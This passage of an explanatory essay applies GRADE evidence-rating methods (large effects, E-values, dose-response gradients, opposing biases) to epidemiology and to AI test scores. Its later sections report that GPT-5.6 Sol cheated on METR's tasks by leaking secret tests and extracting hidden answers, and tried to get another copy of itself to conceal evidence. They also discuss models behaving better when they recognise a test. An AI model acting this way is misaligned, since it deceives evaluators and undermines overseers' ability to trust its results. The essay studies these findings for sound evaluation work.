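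VanderWeele and Mathur decline to set a cut-off for a large E-value, because what counts as large depends on the outcome and on what the investigators have already adjusted for. They suggest comparing the E-value with the strongest known associations between other factors and the same outcome. The same comparison is a sensible way to apply GRADE's fixed thresholds. In the Swedish data, no single factor changed the rate of psychiatric diagnosis by more than about threefold, so none of them alone could have produced a relative risk of 2. In lung cancer, smoking alone multiplies the risk by more than 9.47, so a reviewer should distrust even a relative risk of 5 for any exposure that is correlated with smoking.

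### Errors that the E-value does not cover

The E-value concerns confounding alone. VanderWeele and Ding warn that investigators must consider measurement error, selection bias and missing data separately.

Selection bias arises when the way people enter a study distorts the comparison. Suppose that in a case-control study of a harmless exposure, sick people are twice as likely to take part if they have been exposed, while healthy people take part equally often either way. The odds ratio will be 2. Its E-value of 3.41 may look reassuring but is irrelevant here, because the error comes from selection and not from a hidden cause. *Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias* describes separate bounds that Smith and VanderWeele derived for selection bias.

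Measurement error can affect the studies of sleeping position because investigators may have to ask parents about it after a baby has died. Suppose that position makes no difference, that 30% of all babies sleep on their fronts, and that parents of living babies report this correctly. For false memories to create an odds ratio of 4.46, about half of the bereaved parents whose babies had slept on their backs would have to report that their babies had slept on their fronts, which is hard to believe. A large effect can therefore make recall error, as well as confounding, a less likely explanation, but a reviewer needs a separate calculation for each.

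### What happens to very large effects in later trials

An estimate can also be very large by chance, even in a randomized trial. In *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012) studied how common very large effects are and what they look like. They used the 2010 Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, which gave them about 85,000 meta-analyses, according to Stanford Medicine's *Studies reporting 'very large' effects of new medical interventions frequently wrong* (2012). They defined a very large effect as a statistically significant odds ratio of at least 5. They sorted the meta-analyses by whether the first trial, a later trial or no trial had found one, and examined 250 randomly chosen topics from each group.

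Just under 10% of studies found a very large effect, the broadcaster KQED reported, and more than 90% of those effects did not hold up in further research. Ioannidis told KQED that the effects had mostly become much smaller rather than disappeared. They tended to come from trials with fewer than 100 participants, according to The Scientist's *Beware of Striking Medical Studies*. In the whole database, Pereira and colleagues found only one treatment with a large benefit for survival and no major concerns about the evidence. It was a machine that puts oxygen into the blood of newborns with severe respiratory failure, according to Medical Xpress' *Most large treatment effects of medical interventions come from small studies* (2012).

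Selection explains most of this shrinkage. Suppose that a hundred teams each test a treatment that truly doubles the recovery rate, from 10% to 20%, with 50 patients in each group. By chance, eight or nine of the teams will find a relative risk of 5 or more, usually because only one or two of their untreated patients happened to recover. If journals and newspapers report only those results, every published figure will be at least two and a half times too high. When other teams repeat the trials, the relative risk will usually fall back towards 2. With 500 patients in each group, hardly any team would find a relative risk of 5 or more.

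Small trials of COVID-19 treatments also tended to exaggerate benefits. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* compared small and large randomised trials, and the small trials gave the more extreme estimate in nearly three quarters of the meta-analyses. Their odds ratios were on average 0.85 times those of the large trials, which made the treatments look more effective. The exaggeration was greater for small trials published before the first large one, with an average ratio of 0.81.

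Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues (2016), in *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker*, asked whether a very large effect in one trial could show that further trials were unnecessary. They searched meta-analyses for trials that found a significant effect with a relative risk of at least 5 or at most 0.2 and were followed by a large trial. According to Physician's Weekly, only 44 of 85,002 meta-analyses (0.05%) qualified. When the original trial had a p-value below 0.001, the later large trial found a significant effect in the same direction in 19 of 21 cases. Nagendran and colleagues still advised against treating a very large effect as a reason to stop running trials, partly because the situation is so rare.

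The two studies are compatible because a very large effect with a very small p-value is usually good evidence that a treatment works but poor evidence that it works five times as well as the alternative. Reviewers who rate up are normally concerned with whether it works. Core GRADE's conditions also remove much of the influence of chance. Reviewers apply the thresholds to an estimate pooled from all the studies and require a narrow confidence interval, so a single small trial would seldom qualify.

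### A test score that rose 125-fold

The thresholds are harder to apply when the outcome is a score on an AI test. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments, in March 2026. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), as revised in April, reports that the best model available at the release scored 0.50%. The Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard test set-up, which allows like-for-like comparison between models.

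If we treat the score as a success rate, the relative risk of success is 62.7 divided by 0.50, or about 125, which is far past the threshold for rating up two levels. But the failure rate fell from 99.5% to 37.3%, a relative risk of 0.37. That is below 0.5 but well above 0.2, so it justifies rating up one level. The E-value for the same scores is about 250 if one counts successes and 4.8 if one counts failures.

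Medical reviewers rarely have to choose between counting successes and counting failures, because they usually count a bad event that happens to few people. If 1 in 1,000 babies who sleep on their backs died and 4.46 in 1,000 who sleep on their fronts did, the relative risk of death would be 4.46 and the relative risk of survival would be 0.997, and reviewers would report the first figure. AI researchers have no equally obvious convention, and the measure that shows the larger effect changes as a test gets easier for the models. A rise in the success rate from 0.5% to 5% is a tenfold increase that hardly changes the failure rate, while a rise from 90% to 99% cuts the failure rate tenfold but hardly changes the success rate.

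The ratio of successes is also unstable when the starting score is close to zero. A few more successes in March would have raised the earlier models' score from 0.5% to 1%. The ratio would then have dropped from 125 to 63, while the relative risk of failure would have stayed at about 0.38.

An odds ratio shows an equally strong effect whether one counts successes or failures, since one ratio is the inverse of the other. Here it is about 335. But an odds ratio is far from the relative risk when the outcome is common, and the methodological tutorial recommends taking its square root in such cases. The result is about 18, which is still past the threshold for rating up two levels, although the conversion is rough when one of the rates is as low as 0.5%.

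A more basic difficulty is that the modelling behind the thresholds assumes many people in each group, with a hidden factor spread unevenly among them. A comparison of two AI models has only one model on each side, so anything that GPT-6 Astra had and the earlier model lacked, such as better training data or a new way of managing long tasks, is as unevenly spread as possible. A hidden cause of smokers' lung cancer had to be both very unevenly spread and very strong, but a hidden cause here only has to be strong. When the starting score is 0.5%, a single change in method could plausibly multiply it many times.

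So the size of the jump is almost no evidence that a particular ingredient, such as more training compute, caused it. The claim that GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than the March models on this test doesn't need rating up, because the Foundation measured both scores directly.

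## When does a dose-response gradient raise certainty?

The thresholds for large effects apply to a comparison between exposed and unexposed people. When the amount of exposure varies, reviewers can also look for a dose-response gradient. For example, British doctors who smoked more cigarettes per day had higher death rates from lung cancer.

GRADE's early instructions on gradients were brief, and reviewers applied them unevenly. A survey of nutrition reviews found that reviewers had rated up 123 of 371 outcomes for a gradient. In 55% of those cases, they had already rated the evidence down for some other reason, and GRADE advises against rating up after that. *GRADE guidance 38* (Murad, Verbeek and colleagues, 2023) replaced these instructions with a two-step procedure. Reviewers first decide whether the gradient is credible, and consider rating up only if it is.

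Reviewers judge a gradient's credibility by asking whether the analysis was sound, whether confounding could have produced the gradient, whether it might come from differences between studies (ecological bias), whether it is consistent across studies, and whether other kinds of evidence support it. Analysis and confounding matter most, and serious doubt about either is enough to stop reviewers from rating up.

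### The shapes a gradient can take

Most gradients in medicine are monotonic, meaning the outcome never reverses direction as the dose rises. The simplest is a straight line. In a log-linear gradient, each extra unit of exposure multiplies the rate by the same factor. If the factor is 1.2, the relative risks at zero, one, two and three units are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73, so the curve gets steeper. In a log-log gradient, each doubling of the exposure multiplies the rate by the same factor. If that factor is also 1.2, the risks at one, two, four and eight units, relative to the risk at one unit, are the same four values, so the curve flattens. A monotonic gradient can also have a threshold, below which the exposure has no effect.

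Other gradients change direction. A meta-analysis of more than 200 cohort studies found a J-shaped relation between body mass index and death, with higher death rates among both very thin and heavy people. Murad and colleagues allow reviewers to rate up for such a curve. The justification is that researchers can predict the outcome from the exposure, even though more exposure doesn't always lead to more of the outcome. This is more convincing when the same curve appears in many settings, and the J shape appeared in men and women and in smokers and non-smokers.

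Finding the same pattern in several groups is weaker support if the same error could occur in every group. Illness often makes people lose weight before it kills them, which could raise the death rate among thin people in all these groups even if thinness were harmless.

### Why two doses are too few

A review of observational studies found that the relative risk of cardiovascular events with rofecoxib, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, was 1.33 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.79) at doses up to 25 mg a day and 2.19 (1.64 to 2.91) at higher doses. The 2011 GRADE paper that MAGICapp reprints gives these figures as an example of a gradient that increases confidence. The Cochrane chapter still uses this example, on the grounds that the gradient and the large effect at high doses make residual confounding a much less likely explanation.

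Murad and colleagues use the same figures to illustrate a gradient that reviewers should doubt, even though the difference between the two doses is statistically significant. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, whatever the true relation is, so there is no leftover error to show that the model is wrong. Estimating that error takes at least three doses, and more if the gradient is curved. Treating the comparison group as a dose of zero would supply a third point, but people who take no rofecoxib may also differ in health from those who do.

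More doses also make a chance gradient less likely. If an exposure has no effect and the estimates are equally precise, two estimates will be in rising order half the time, and four about once in 24 times.

The disagreement is partly about which claim the reviewers are rating. The rofecoxib figures are reasonable evidence that the risk is higher above 25 mg than below it. They give almost no information about the shape of the relation, such as whether doubling the dose doubles the extra risk.

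Some other examples in the 2011 paper have more levels of exposure. Babies grow most slowly on breast milk alone, faster on a mixture of breast milk and formula, and fastest on formula alone. Among patients with sepsis and low blood pressure, mortality increases with each hour before they receive antibiotics.

### How a confounder produces a gradient

A harmless exposure will show a gradient if it is closely associated with a confounder that has its own gradient with the outcome. Murad and colleagues expect both conditions to be common. A confounder is by definition associated with the exposure, and something that causes a disease usually causes more of it in larger amounts.

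The invented coffee drinkers from earlier illustrate this. Coffee is again harmless, and cancer occurs in 30 of every 10,000 smokers and 10 of every 10,000 non-smokers. Suppose now that people who drink more coffee are more likely to smoke. The last column includes only people who say they don't smoke, assuming that half of the smokers at every level of coffee drinking deny smoking.

| Cups a day | Share who smoke | Cancers per 10,000 | Relative risk | Relative risk among self-declared non-smokers |
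|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–2 | 30% | 16 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| 3–4 | 45% | 19 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| 5 or more | 60% | 22 | 1.57 | 1.52 |

The relative risk rises smoothly over four levels of coffee drinking, although coffee has no effect. The gradient comes entirely from the share of people who smoke, which grows with coffee drinking, so it would appear even if smokers who drink a lot of coffee smoked no more cigarettes than other smokers. Leaving out the people who admit to smoking barely flattens the gradient.

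A real example is trisomy 21 (Down's syndrome), which becomes more common with birth order. This is because the risk rises with the mother's age, and mothers are older when they have their later children, rather than because birth order itself causes the condition.

Confounding is harder to isolate in studies of red meat. Cardiovascular disease rises with the amount of red meat people eat, but many other features of their diet vary with it too, so it is hard to tell which is responsible. Murad and colleagues advise against rating up for this gradient because residual confounding is so likely. More generally, reviewers should not rate up if the studies failed to adjust for plausible confounders or if known residual confounding remains a serious concern.

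### Coffee and pancreatic cancer

In a 1981 case-control study, the adjusted relative risk of pancreatic cancer was 1.0 for people who drank no coffee, 2.1 for one or two cups a day, 2.8 for three or four, and 3.2 for five or more. Prospective studies, which ask people about their habits before anyone falls ill, later showed that there was no causal relation. Murad and colleagues and Guyatt and colleagues both attribute the gradient to smoking.

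The figures that Murad and colleagues give for smoking are too small to explain the association between coffee and pancreatic cancer. They cite a meta-analysis of 42 studies in which the relative risks of pancreatic cancer were 1.5, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 for people who smoked 10, 20, 30 and 40 cigarettes a day. Confounding by smoking could therefore produce a relative risk of at most 2.1 for coffee, and only if everyone who drank five cups smoked 40 cigarettes a day and nobody who avoided coffee smoked.

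Real differences in smoking are much smaller than that. If half of the heaviest coffee drinkers and a fifth of people who avoided coffee smoked 20 cigarettes a day, smoking alone would create a false relative risk of about 1.2. Smoking may have contributed to the gradient, but something else must have produced most of it.

The risk rises most between no coffee and one or two cups, and is only about 1.5 times higher at five cups than at one or two. This suggests that the people recorded as drinking no coffee were unusual in some way. The choice of comparison patients may explain this. If they were in hospital with other illnesses, some may have given up coffee because it upset their stomachs.

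Suppose coffee is harmless, and 100 cancer patients and 100 comparison patients had identical coffee habits before any of them became ill. Among the comparison patients, 20% of those who drank three or four cups and 30% of those who drank five or more then gave up coffee because of their illness.

| Cups a day | Cancer patients | Comparison patients before illness | Comparison patients as recorded | Odds ratio | Published relative risk |
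|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 22 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1–2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 3–4 | 30 | 30 | 24 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 or more | 20 | 20 | 14 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Twelve people who stopped drinking coffee are enough to reproduce the published gradient almost exactly. These numbers are invented, so they can't establish that this happened. That depends on what illnesses the comparison patients had and whether they had changed their habits. But the example shows that a small error in choosing comparison patients could have produced the gradient, while smoking could not have.

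The prospective studies also fit this explanation better. Recording people's coffee drinking before they fall ill removes the problem with comparison patients, but smokers still drink more coffee. If smoking had produced most of the gradient, the prospective studies should have found some of it too, unless they adjusted for smoking much better.

A reviewer who applied Murad and colleagues' five questions to the coffee studies would probably not have rated the evidence up, because smoking is an obvious confounder. But if the investigators had measured smoking perfectly, the gradient might have met the criteria, since it had four levels and several case-control studies had found one. Studies that share a design may agree only because they all chose their comparison patients in the same faulty way. Reviewers have to catch this error when they assess the risk of bias, before they consider the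 gradient.

### Does a gradient make hidden bias less likely?

Murad and colleagues, citing work by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, state that a dose-response gradient does not make confounding less likely. This seems to undercut the reason for rating up certainty when there is a gradient.

A gradient rules out hidden causes that don't vary with the dose, but explaining the whole gradient does not always take a stronger hidden cause than explaining the highest dose alone. Suppose a study finds relative risks of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 at four rising doses, starting from no exposure. The E-value for 1.6 is 2.58, so a hidden cause that multiplied the risk by 2.58 could explain the result at the highest dose if everyone at that dose had it and 39% of unexposed people did. The same cause would explain the middle results if 59% and 80% of the people at those doses had it, so those results only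 restrict how common the cause is at each dose.

Another study might find a relative risk of 3.0 at every dose above zero. It would have no gradient among exposed people, but its E-value would be 5.45, so confounding would be a much less likely explanation than in the first study.

A gradient helps most when the effect at the highest dose is much larger than the average effect, as it was for lung cancer among the British doctors. In *The cross-cut statistic and its sensitivity to bias in observational studies*, Rosenbaum (2016) describes a common way to use this, in which researchers remove the middle doses and middle responses from a table and calculate a risk or odds ratio from the remaining corners. He thinks the practice comes from the kind of argument Cornfield made about smoking.

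Murad and colleagues warn that comparing only the highest and lowest dose groups has poor statistical properties, can produce larger effect estimates than an analysis of all the doses, and is sensitive to errors in sorting people into groups.

### Differences between studies

A gradient is more credible if it appears within studies as well as between them. One meta-analysis found more heart failure in studies where people ate more eggs, but several of the included studies found no gradient among their own participants. The gradient between studies may reflect differences in location or in the kinds of people they recruited.

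Suppose people in three countries eat an average of two, four and six eggs a week, and 10, 14 and 18 in every 1,000 develop heart failure, respectively. Within each country, people who eat many eggs get heart failure no more often than people who eat few. A graph with one point per country would show a straight line even though eggs had no effect. Applying the pattern between countries to the individuals within them is a mistake called ecological bias.

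Sometimes researchers can look for a gradient only by comparing studies. A meta-analysis found that depression and anxiety worsened steadily as governments imposed stricter measures against COVID-19. Everyone in a given place at a given time faced much the same measures, so the researchers needed studies from different places to get enough variation in the dose.

Reviewers also check whether the gradient's size and shape are similar across studies. Studies conflict on whether diabetes increases with potato consumption, whereas studies of physical activity consistently find less heart failure among more active people. Murad and colleagues know of no reliable statistical method for this judgment and suggest plotting the studies' curves and comparing them by eye. A small study that finds no gradient may have too few participants to detect one, so it doesn't necessarily contradict larger studies.

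The remaining question is whether indirect evidence, such as a known biological mechanism, supports the gradient. Proposed cellular mechanisms could explain why lung cancer rises with the amount of arsenic in drinking water. By contrast, no clear biological evidence explains why people who eat more chocolate have less type 2 diabetes. Murad and colleagues caution that biological explanations can mislead and that researchers often misuse them. A plausible mechanism should count for less if researchers proposed it only after seeing the gradient.

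### Rating up by one level

If the gradient is credible, reviewers can rate the evidence up by one level, usually from low to moderate. They should not rate up by two, even if nobody can name a plausible confounder, because an unknown one may still exist. Murad and colleagues also warn against counting the same problem twice. If reviewers have already rated down because the studies' results are inconsistent, they need not rate down again because the gradients differ between studies.

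### What a credible gradient supports

A gradient increases certainty that the exposure has some effect, and also certainty about the effects at particular doses. If relative risk rises steadily across five levels of exposure, a reviewer can be more confident that the relative risk midway between the third and fourth levels lies between the estimates for those two. Certainty may be lower at the highest and lowest levels, because the evidence for each level can come from different studies.

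Using a gradient to support the estimates that produced it may be circular. Murad and colleagues recognise this and regard replication in several studies as the remedy. They find the argument about intermediate doses less clear for curves that change direction, where the effect between two doses could be higher or lower than at either.

A dose-response gradient does not show that an effect is large. The relative risk of heart attack from air pollution is about 1.01. This small effect can matter for public health because so many people breathe polluted air, but it would still be small if it showed a gradient.

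Reviewers should also present results in a way that fits the claim they are rating. If readers only need to know whether there is an effect, reviewers can compare any exposure with none, or the highest exposure with the lowest. These comparisons mix different doses or discard the middle ones, so they are less useful to readers choosing a dose. For those readers, reviewers can give the effect of each added unit or a separate estimate for each dose.

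A review of studies of exercise and severe COVID-19 found less severe illness among people who exercised regularly, but the dose-response curve flattened at about 500 MET-minutes a week (exercise time weighted by intensity), or roughly 150 minutes of moderate aerobic exercise. The gradient supports the claim that exercise helps, and the flattening suggests that most of the benefit comes from the first 150 minutes.

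A meta-analysis of radiotherapy after prostate surgery found that relapse-free survival improved by 2% for each extra gray, the unit of radiation dose. Clinicians were unsure whether to give 66 or 76 gray, and the investigators proposed a trial of those two doses. The gradient made it more credible that radiotherapy has an effect, but it did not settle whether the larger dose was worth its harms.

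### When observational evidence starts at high

Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, or ROBINS-E for exposures, can start observational evidence at high certainty and then rate it down for bias. When they do, the eighteenth paper in the *GRADE guidelines* series advises them to consider the reasons for rating up as well.

Murad and colleagues suggest that reviewers judge the risk of bias in each study and then across all the studies for an outcome. A credible gradient can then reduce how far they rate the evidence down. Evidence that would have fallen two levels, from high to low, might fall only one, to moderate. It would also end at moderate if it had started at low and reviewers had rated it up for the gradient. Guyatt and colleagues agree that the two approaches should give the same final rating.

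Under ROBINS-I, a gradient cannot offset rating down for serious concern about residual confounding. The usual approach is close to this in practice. It starts evidence at low because of possible confounding and allows a gradient to raise it, but not when a known confounder remains a serious concern. Under both approaches, a gradient can offset the general worry that unknown confounders might exist, but not a specific confounder that the studies failed to control.

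This distinction is harder to apply with ROBINS-I, because reviewers have to remember how much of their two-level reduction was for confounding and how much for other biases. Guyatt and colleagues report that teams often used the first version of the tool incorrectly and found its instructions unclear. They also describe an alternative in which studies with a credible gradient start at moderate certainty, so reviewers do not have to subtract levels for bias and then restore one.

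## What if the remaining biases work against the finding?

A dose-response gradient can't make up for a known confounder that the studies failed to control, but reviewers can sometimes work out which way that confounder pushed the result. If it made the effect look smaller, removing it would strengthen the finding. GRADE's third reason for rating up therefore covers effects that every plausible bias would have shrunk, and findings of no effect where every plausible bias would have created one.

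### Effects that bias would have shrunk

In the Handbook, Schünemann and colleagues give the example of condoms and HIV. Five observational studies of men in homosexual relationships produced a pooled relative risk of 0.34 for condom users (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.54). The analysis did not adjust for the number of partners. Condom users tend to have more partners, which raises their risk of infection, so the omission made condoms look less protective than they are.

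Suppose that 40% of condom users and 20% of other men have many partners, and that having many partners triples the risk. If condoms did nothing, condom users would have 1.29 times the risk of other men. Dividing the observed relative risk of 0.34 by 1.29 gives a true relative risk of about 0.26.

The size of the effect would not be enough to rate this evidence up under Core GRADE, because the interval extends slightly past 0.5. The higher rating therefore depends on the argument about partners, which covers only one bias. Men who use condoms may also take other precautions, such as avoiding partners they know to be infected, which would make condoms look more protective than they are. A reviewer who finds that plausible can't conclude that every plausible bias works against the finding.

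A systematic review covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in American private for-profit hospitals than in private not-for-profit ones. Patients in the not-for-profit hospitals were probably sicker. The for-profit hospitals probably also admitted more well-insured patients, whose coverage could have paid for better care for everyone there. Both differences would make for-profit hospitals look safer than they are, yet their death rates were still higher. The Handbook and Schünemann and colleagues' chapter for Cochrane both suggest that reviewers might rate this evidence moderate instead of low.

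### No effect although bias should have created one

The diabetes drug phenformin causes lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and the related drug metformin was suspected of causing it too. Very large observational studies found no association between metformin and lactic acidosis. Doctors who knew of the suspicion would have looked harder for the condition in patients on metformin and reported it more often, which should have created an association even if the drug was harmless. The Handbook would raise this evidence by one level, and the Cochrane chapter considers that it might deserve a high rating.

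The Handbook applies the same reasoning to the MMR vaccine. People who had heard that it might cause autism would probably have over-reported autism in vaccinated children, but systematic reviews found no association. People who fear a harm tend to look for it, so the argument is particularly useful for questions of safety, as Epistemonikos' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* points out.

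Neither guide discusses a complication in the metformin example. Doctors generally avoid giving metformin to people with severe kidney disease, who are more prone to lactic acidosis. If the comparison groups included such patients, metformin would look safer than it is. The finding is therefore more secure for the patients who usually receive the drug than for those with severe kidney disease.

The direction of bias also can't make up for a lack of data. Lactic acidosis is rare, so a study of a few hundred patients would probably find no cases in either group, whether or not metformin causes it. The argument about metformin depends partly on the studies being very large.

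### Core GRADE's narrower rule

*Rating the quality of a body of evidence*, a review of systems for rating evidence, found that all four systems with GRADE's structure counted bias against the finding as a reason to rate up. Core GRADE treats it only as a reason not to rate down.

Guyatt and colleagues illustrate this with a meta-analysis of randomised trials that added the drug primaquine to malaria treatment to stop transmission. The trials lacked blinding, which would normally lower confidence in their results. But clinicians who know that a patient is taking an extra drug are more likely to blame symptoms on it, so the lack of blinding should have inflated the number of adverse events with primaquine. The trials found fewer (odds ratio 0.79), and Guyatt and colleagues agree with the reviewers' decision not to rate down for risk of bias.

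The paper's confidence interval, 0.63 to 1.42, doesn't fit that odds ratio. An odds ratio normally lies at the geometric midpoint of its interval, which here would be about 0.95, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. If the upper limit is correct, the data are compatible with an increase of up to 42% in the odds of adverse events. Reviewers would have to consider that separately, under imprecision.

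For randomised trials, the two approaches usually give the same rating. A reviewer can leave the evidence at high, or lower it to moderate and then raise it again. For observational studies, the ratings differ. Under Core GRADE, an opposing bias can keep evidence from falling to very low but can't lift it above low, so the evidence on hospitals would stay at low.

Core GRADE's rule has a reasonable justification, since the direction of a known bias doesn't indicate the direction of an unknown one. But an unknown confounder would have to overcome the known bias as well as produce the observed effect. In the condom example, the E-value is 5.3 for the observed relative risk of 0.34 and 7.0 for the corrected 0.26, so the unmeasured partners make hidden confounding a noticeably less plausible explanation. A weak opposing bias would hardly change the E-value, but the Handbook's rule depends only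 on the bias's direction and would allow the same one-level increase.

Rating evidence up sometimes makes no difference to the final rating. *Alcohol, Intraocular Pressure, and Open-Angle Glaucoma*, a systematic review, started its evidence at low and rated it down for risk of bias and inconsistency. It then rated the evidence up one level on the grounds that accounting for residual confounding would probably strengthen the association, but the final rating was still very low. Rating up was questionable anyway, because most of the studies had a serious or critical risk of bias from residual confounding.

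### Biases in tests of AI ability

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. If testers use poor prompts or allow only one attempt, the model will score lower than it could, so people often describe its score as a lower bound on its ability. This argument resembles the one about condoms, because the tests found an ability even though weak elicitation lowered the scores. But other biases in AI tests raise scores.

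| Source of bias | Likely effect on the measured score |
|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low |
| Test questions that appeared in the training data (contamination) | Too high |
| Grading that rejects correct answers | Too low |
| Grading that accepts wrong answers | Too high |
| Cheating that testers count as success | Too high |
| Cheating that testers count as failure | Too low, if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly |

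SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems graded by automated tests, has had biases in both directions. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, which would lower scores. That is at least about one in six of all 500 problems.

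Nobody can tell from these figures whether a given model's score is too high or too low. If the 82 flawed tests rejected every correct solution from a model that had never seen the problems, that model could score at most 83.6%. A model that had memorised the expected solutions could score higher without being better at programming. The audit concentrated on problems that models failed, so it was more likely to find tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones, which would mostly show up among the problems that models passed. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

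Even when weak elicitation is the only bias, so that each score is a lower bound, the difference between two scores can overstate the true improvement. Suppose an older model could solve 40% of the problems in a test and a newer one 50%. Testers spend little effort on the older model and measure 30%, then tune their prompts carefully for the newer one and measure 48%. Both scores are too low, but the measured improvement is 18 percentage points when the true improvement is 10. Claims about progress need equally good elicitation for both models.

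### Three ways to score the same cheating

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, encountered cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

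METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

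| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates come from the same attempts but differ by a factor of more than 20. To see how this can happen, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which three succeed honestly, two fail honestly and five involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if testers count the cheating attempts as failures, 60% if they discard them and 80% if they count them as successes. If it had been unable to cheat, its success rate would have been between 30% and 80%.

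Counting cheating as failure therefore gives a lower bound on the model's honest ability, but only if the testers catch all the cheating. If one of the three apparently honest successes was an undetected cheat, the honest rate could be as low as 20%. Discarding the cheating attempts instead assumes the model would have done equally well on the tasks where it cheated. That is doubtful, because a model may well cheat more often on tasks it can't otherwise solve. In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the upper limit of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

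How to treat the stolen answers depends on the claim. They should not count as successes if the claim is that GPT-5.6 Sol can do useful software work. But finding and using a bug is also an ability, so the exploits might be the more important result for someone worried about models breaking into computer systems.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. The 11.3-hour figure could not have supported this conclusion by itself, because it is a lower bound and a lower bound can't show that a model lacks an ability.

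### Tests of misbehaviour

When testers are looking for bad behaviour, they will underestimate how often a model misbehaves if it recognises the test and behaves better as a result. Any misbehaviour they do see is more convincing because it appeared despite this bias, but a clean result is less convincing because the bias could have produced it.

An artificial scenario can have the opposite effect. Testers may design a situation in which a model can reach its goal only by deceiving someone. This makes misbehaviour more likely, so a high rate does not show that the model often misbehaves in ordinary use. But if the model still behaves well, the result is more convincing, as it was for metformin.

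Many tests have both biases, because a contrived situation is also easy to recognise as a test. Suppose that a model deceives someone in 20 of 100 runs, and that in half of the runs it recognised the test and behaved well. In the other half, it deceived someone 40% of the time. But if only 1 in 10,000 users puts the model in such a situation, it would deceive about 1 in 25,000 users in ordinary use. The measured 20% therefore underestimates how often the model would deceive someone in that situation and greatly overestimates how often it deceives its users.

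Recognising a test may also make a model behave worse. A model that treats the scenario as a game or fiction might play the villain because nothing seems to be at stake. If that is plausible, testers can't assume that recognition always hides misbehaviour, and they need to examine the model's reasoning in the runs where it misbehaved.

METR applied a version of this argument to GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. OpenAI had told METR about incidents of misbehaviour, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

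The second point is stronger than the first. Catching a model that cheats openly is weak evidence about a model that hides its aims well, because the incidents OpenAI found would not include behaviour that stayed hidden. METR's concern about a clean record is sound for the same reason, although a clean record could also mean the model had improved. Distinguishing improvement from concealment would require access to OpenAI's internal systems, which METR says a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

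### A null result on AI and laboratory biology

In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory biology tasks with or without help from AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. The trial matters for safety because people worry that AI could help novices make biological weapons. If every plausible bias would have exaggerated AI's help, the lack of a difference would be strongly reassuring.

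Some biases might have worked against the null result. For example, participants who knew they had an AI assistant might have tried harder. But other features of the trial could have hidden an effect. The participants were novices and may have been poor at getting useful answers from the models (weak elicitation). The models dated from mid-2025, and later models are considerably more capable. GRADE's third reason for rating up therefore doesn't strengthen the null result for current models.

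The trial also had few successes. The percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it, a relative risk of 0.79. The usual approximation gives a confidence interval of about 0.22 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by more than three quarters to AI nearly tripling it. The Handbook advises reviewers to consider rating down by two levels when events are very few and the interval includes both appreciable benefit and appreciable harm.

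Rating down by two levels would leave the evidence at low certainty for the models in the trial. A reviewer interested in current models should rate down at least one more level for indirectness, to very low. At that rating, the trial provides little evidence either way on whether current models help novices, and a larger trial with current models would be far more informative.

### When "only a lower bound" is a sound argument

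A result is a lower bound if every plausible bias would have made it too low. Poor prompts can make a result too low, but testers also need to have looked for cheating, checked whether the test questions were in the training data, and confirmed that the grading rejects wrong answers, because these problems can make it too high. If a model's success on a task holds up under these checks, it is reasonable to conclude that the model can do at least that much under similar conditions.

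The argument can't show how much more the model can do. A claim that a model's true ability is far above its score needs evidence about the size of the bias, which testers can get by improving the elicitation and rerunning the test. If better prompts, more attempts and better tools raise the score from 30% to 60%, the first result was far too low, and further effort may raise the score again. If several teams try hard and the score stays near 30%, the true figure is probably not much higher.

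Someone who wants to show that a model is safe because it lacks an ability needs an upper bound on that ability instead. Weak elicitation then counts against the claim, so testers should try to make the model succeed. Contamination and lenient grading matter less because they make success easier. A model's failure on a dangerous task is more convincing if skilled testers helped it and some of the answers were in its training data.

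## Are scaling laws dose-response gradients?

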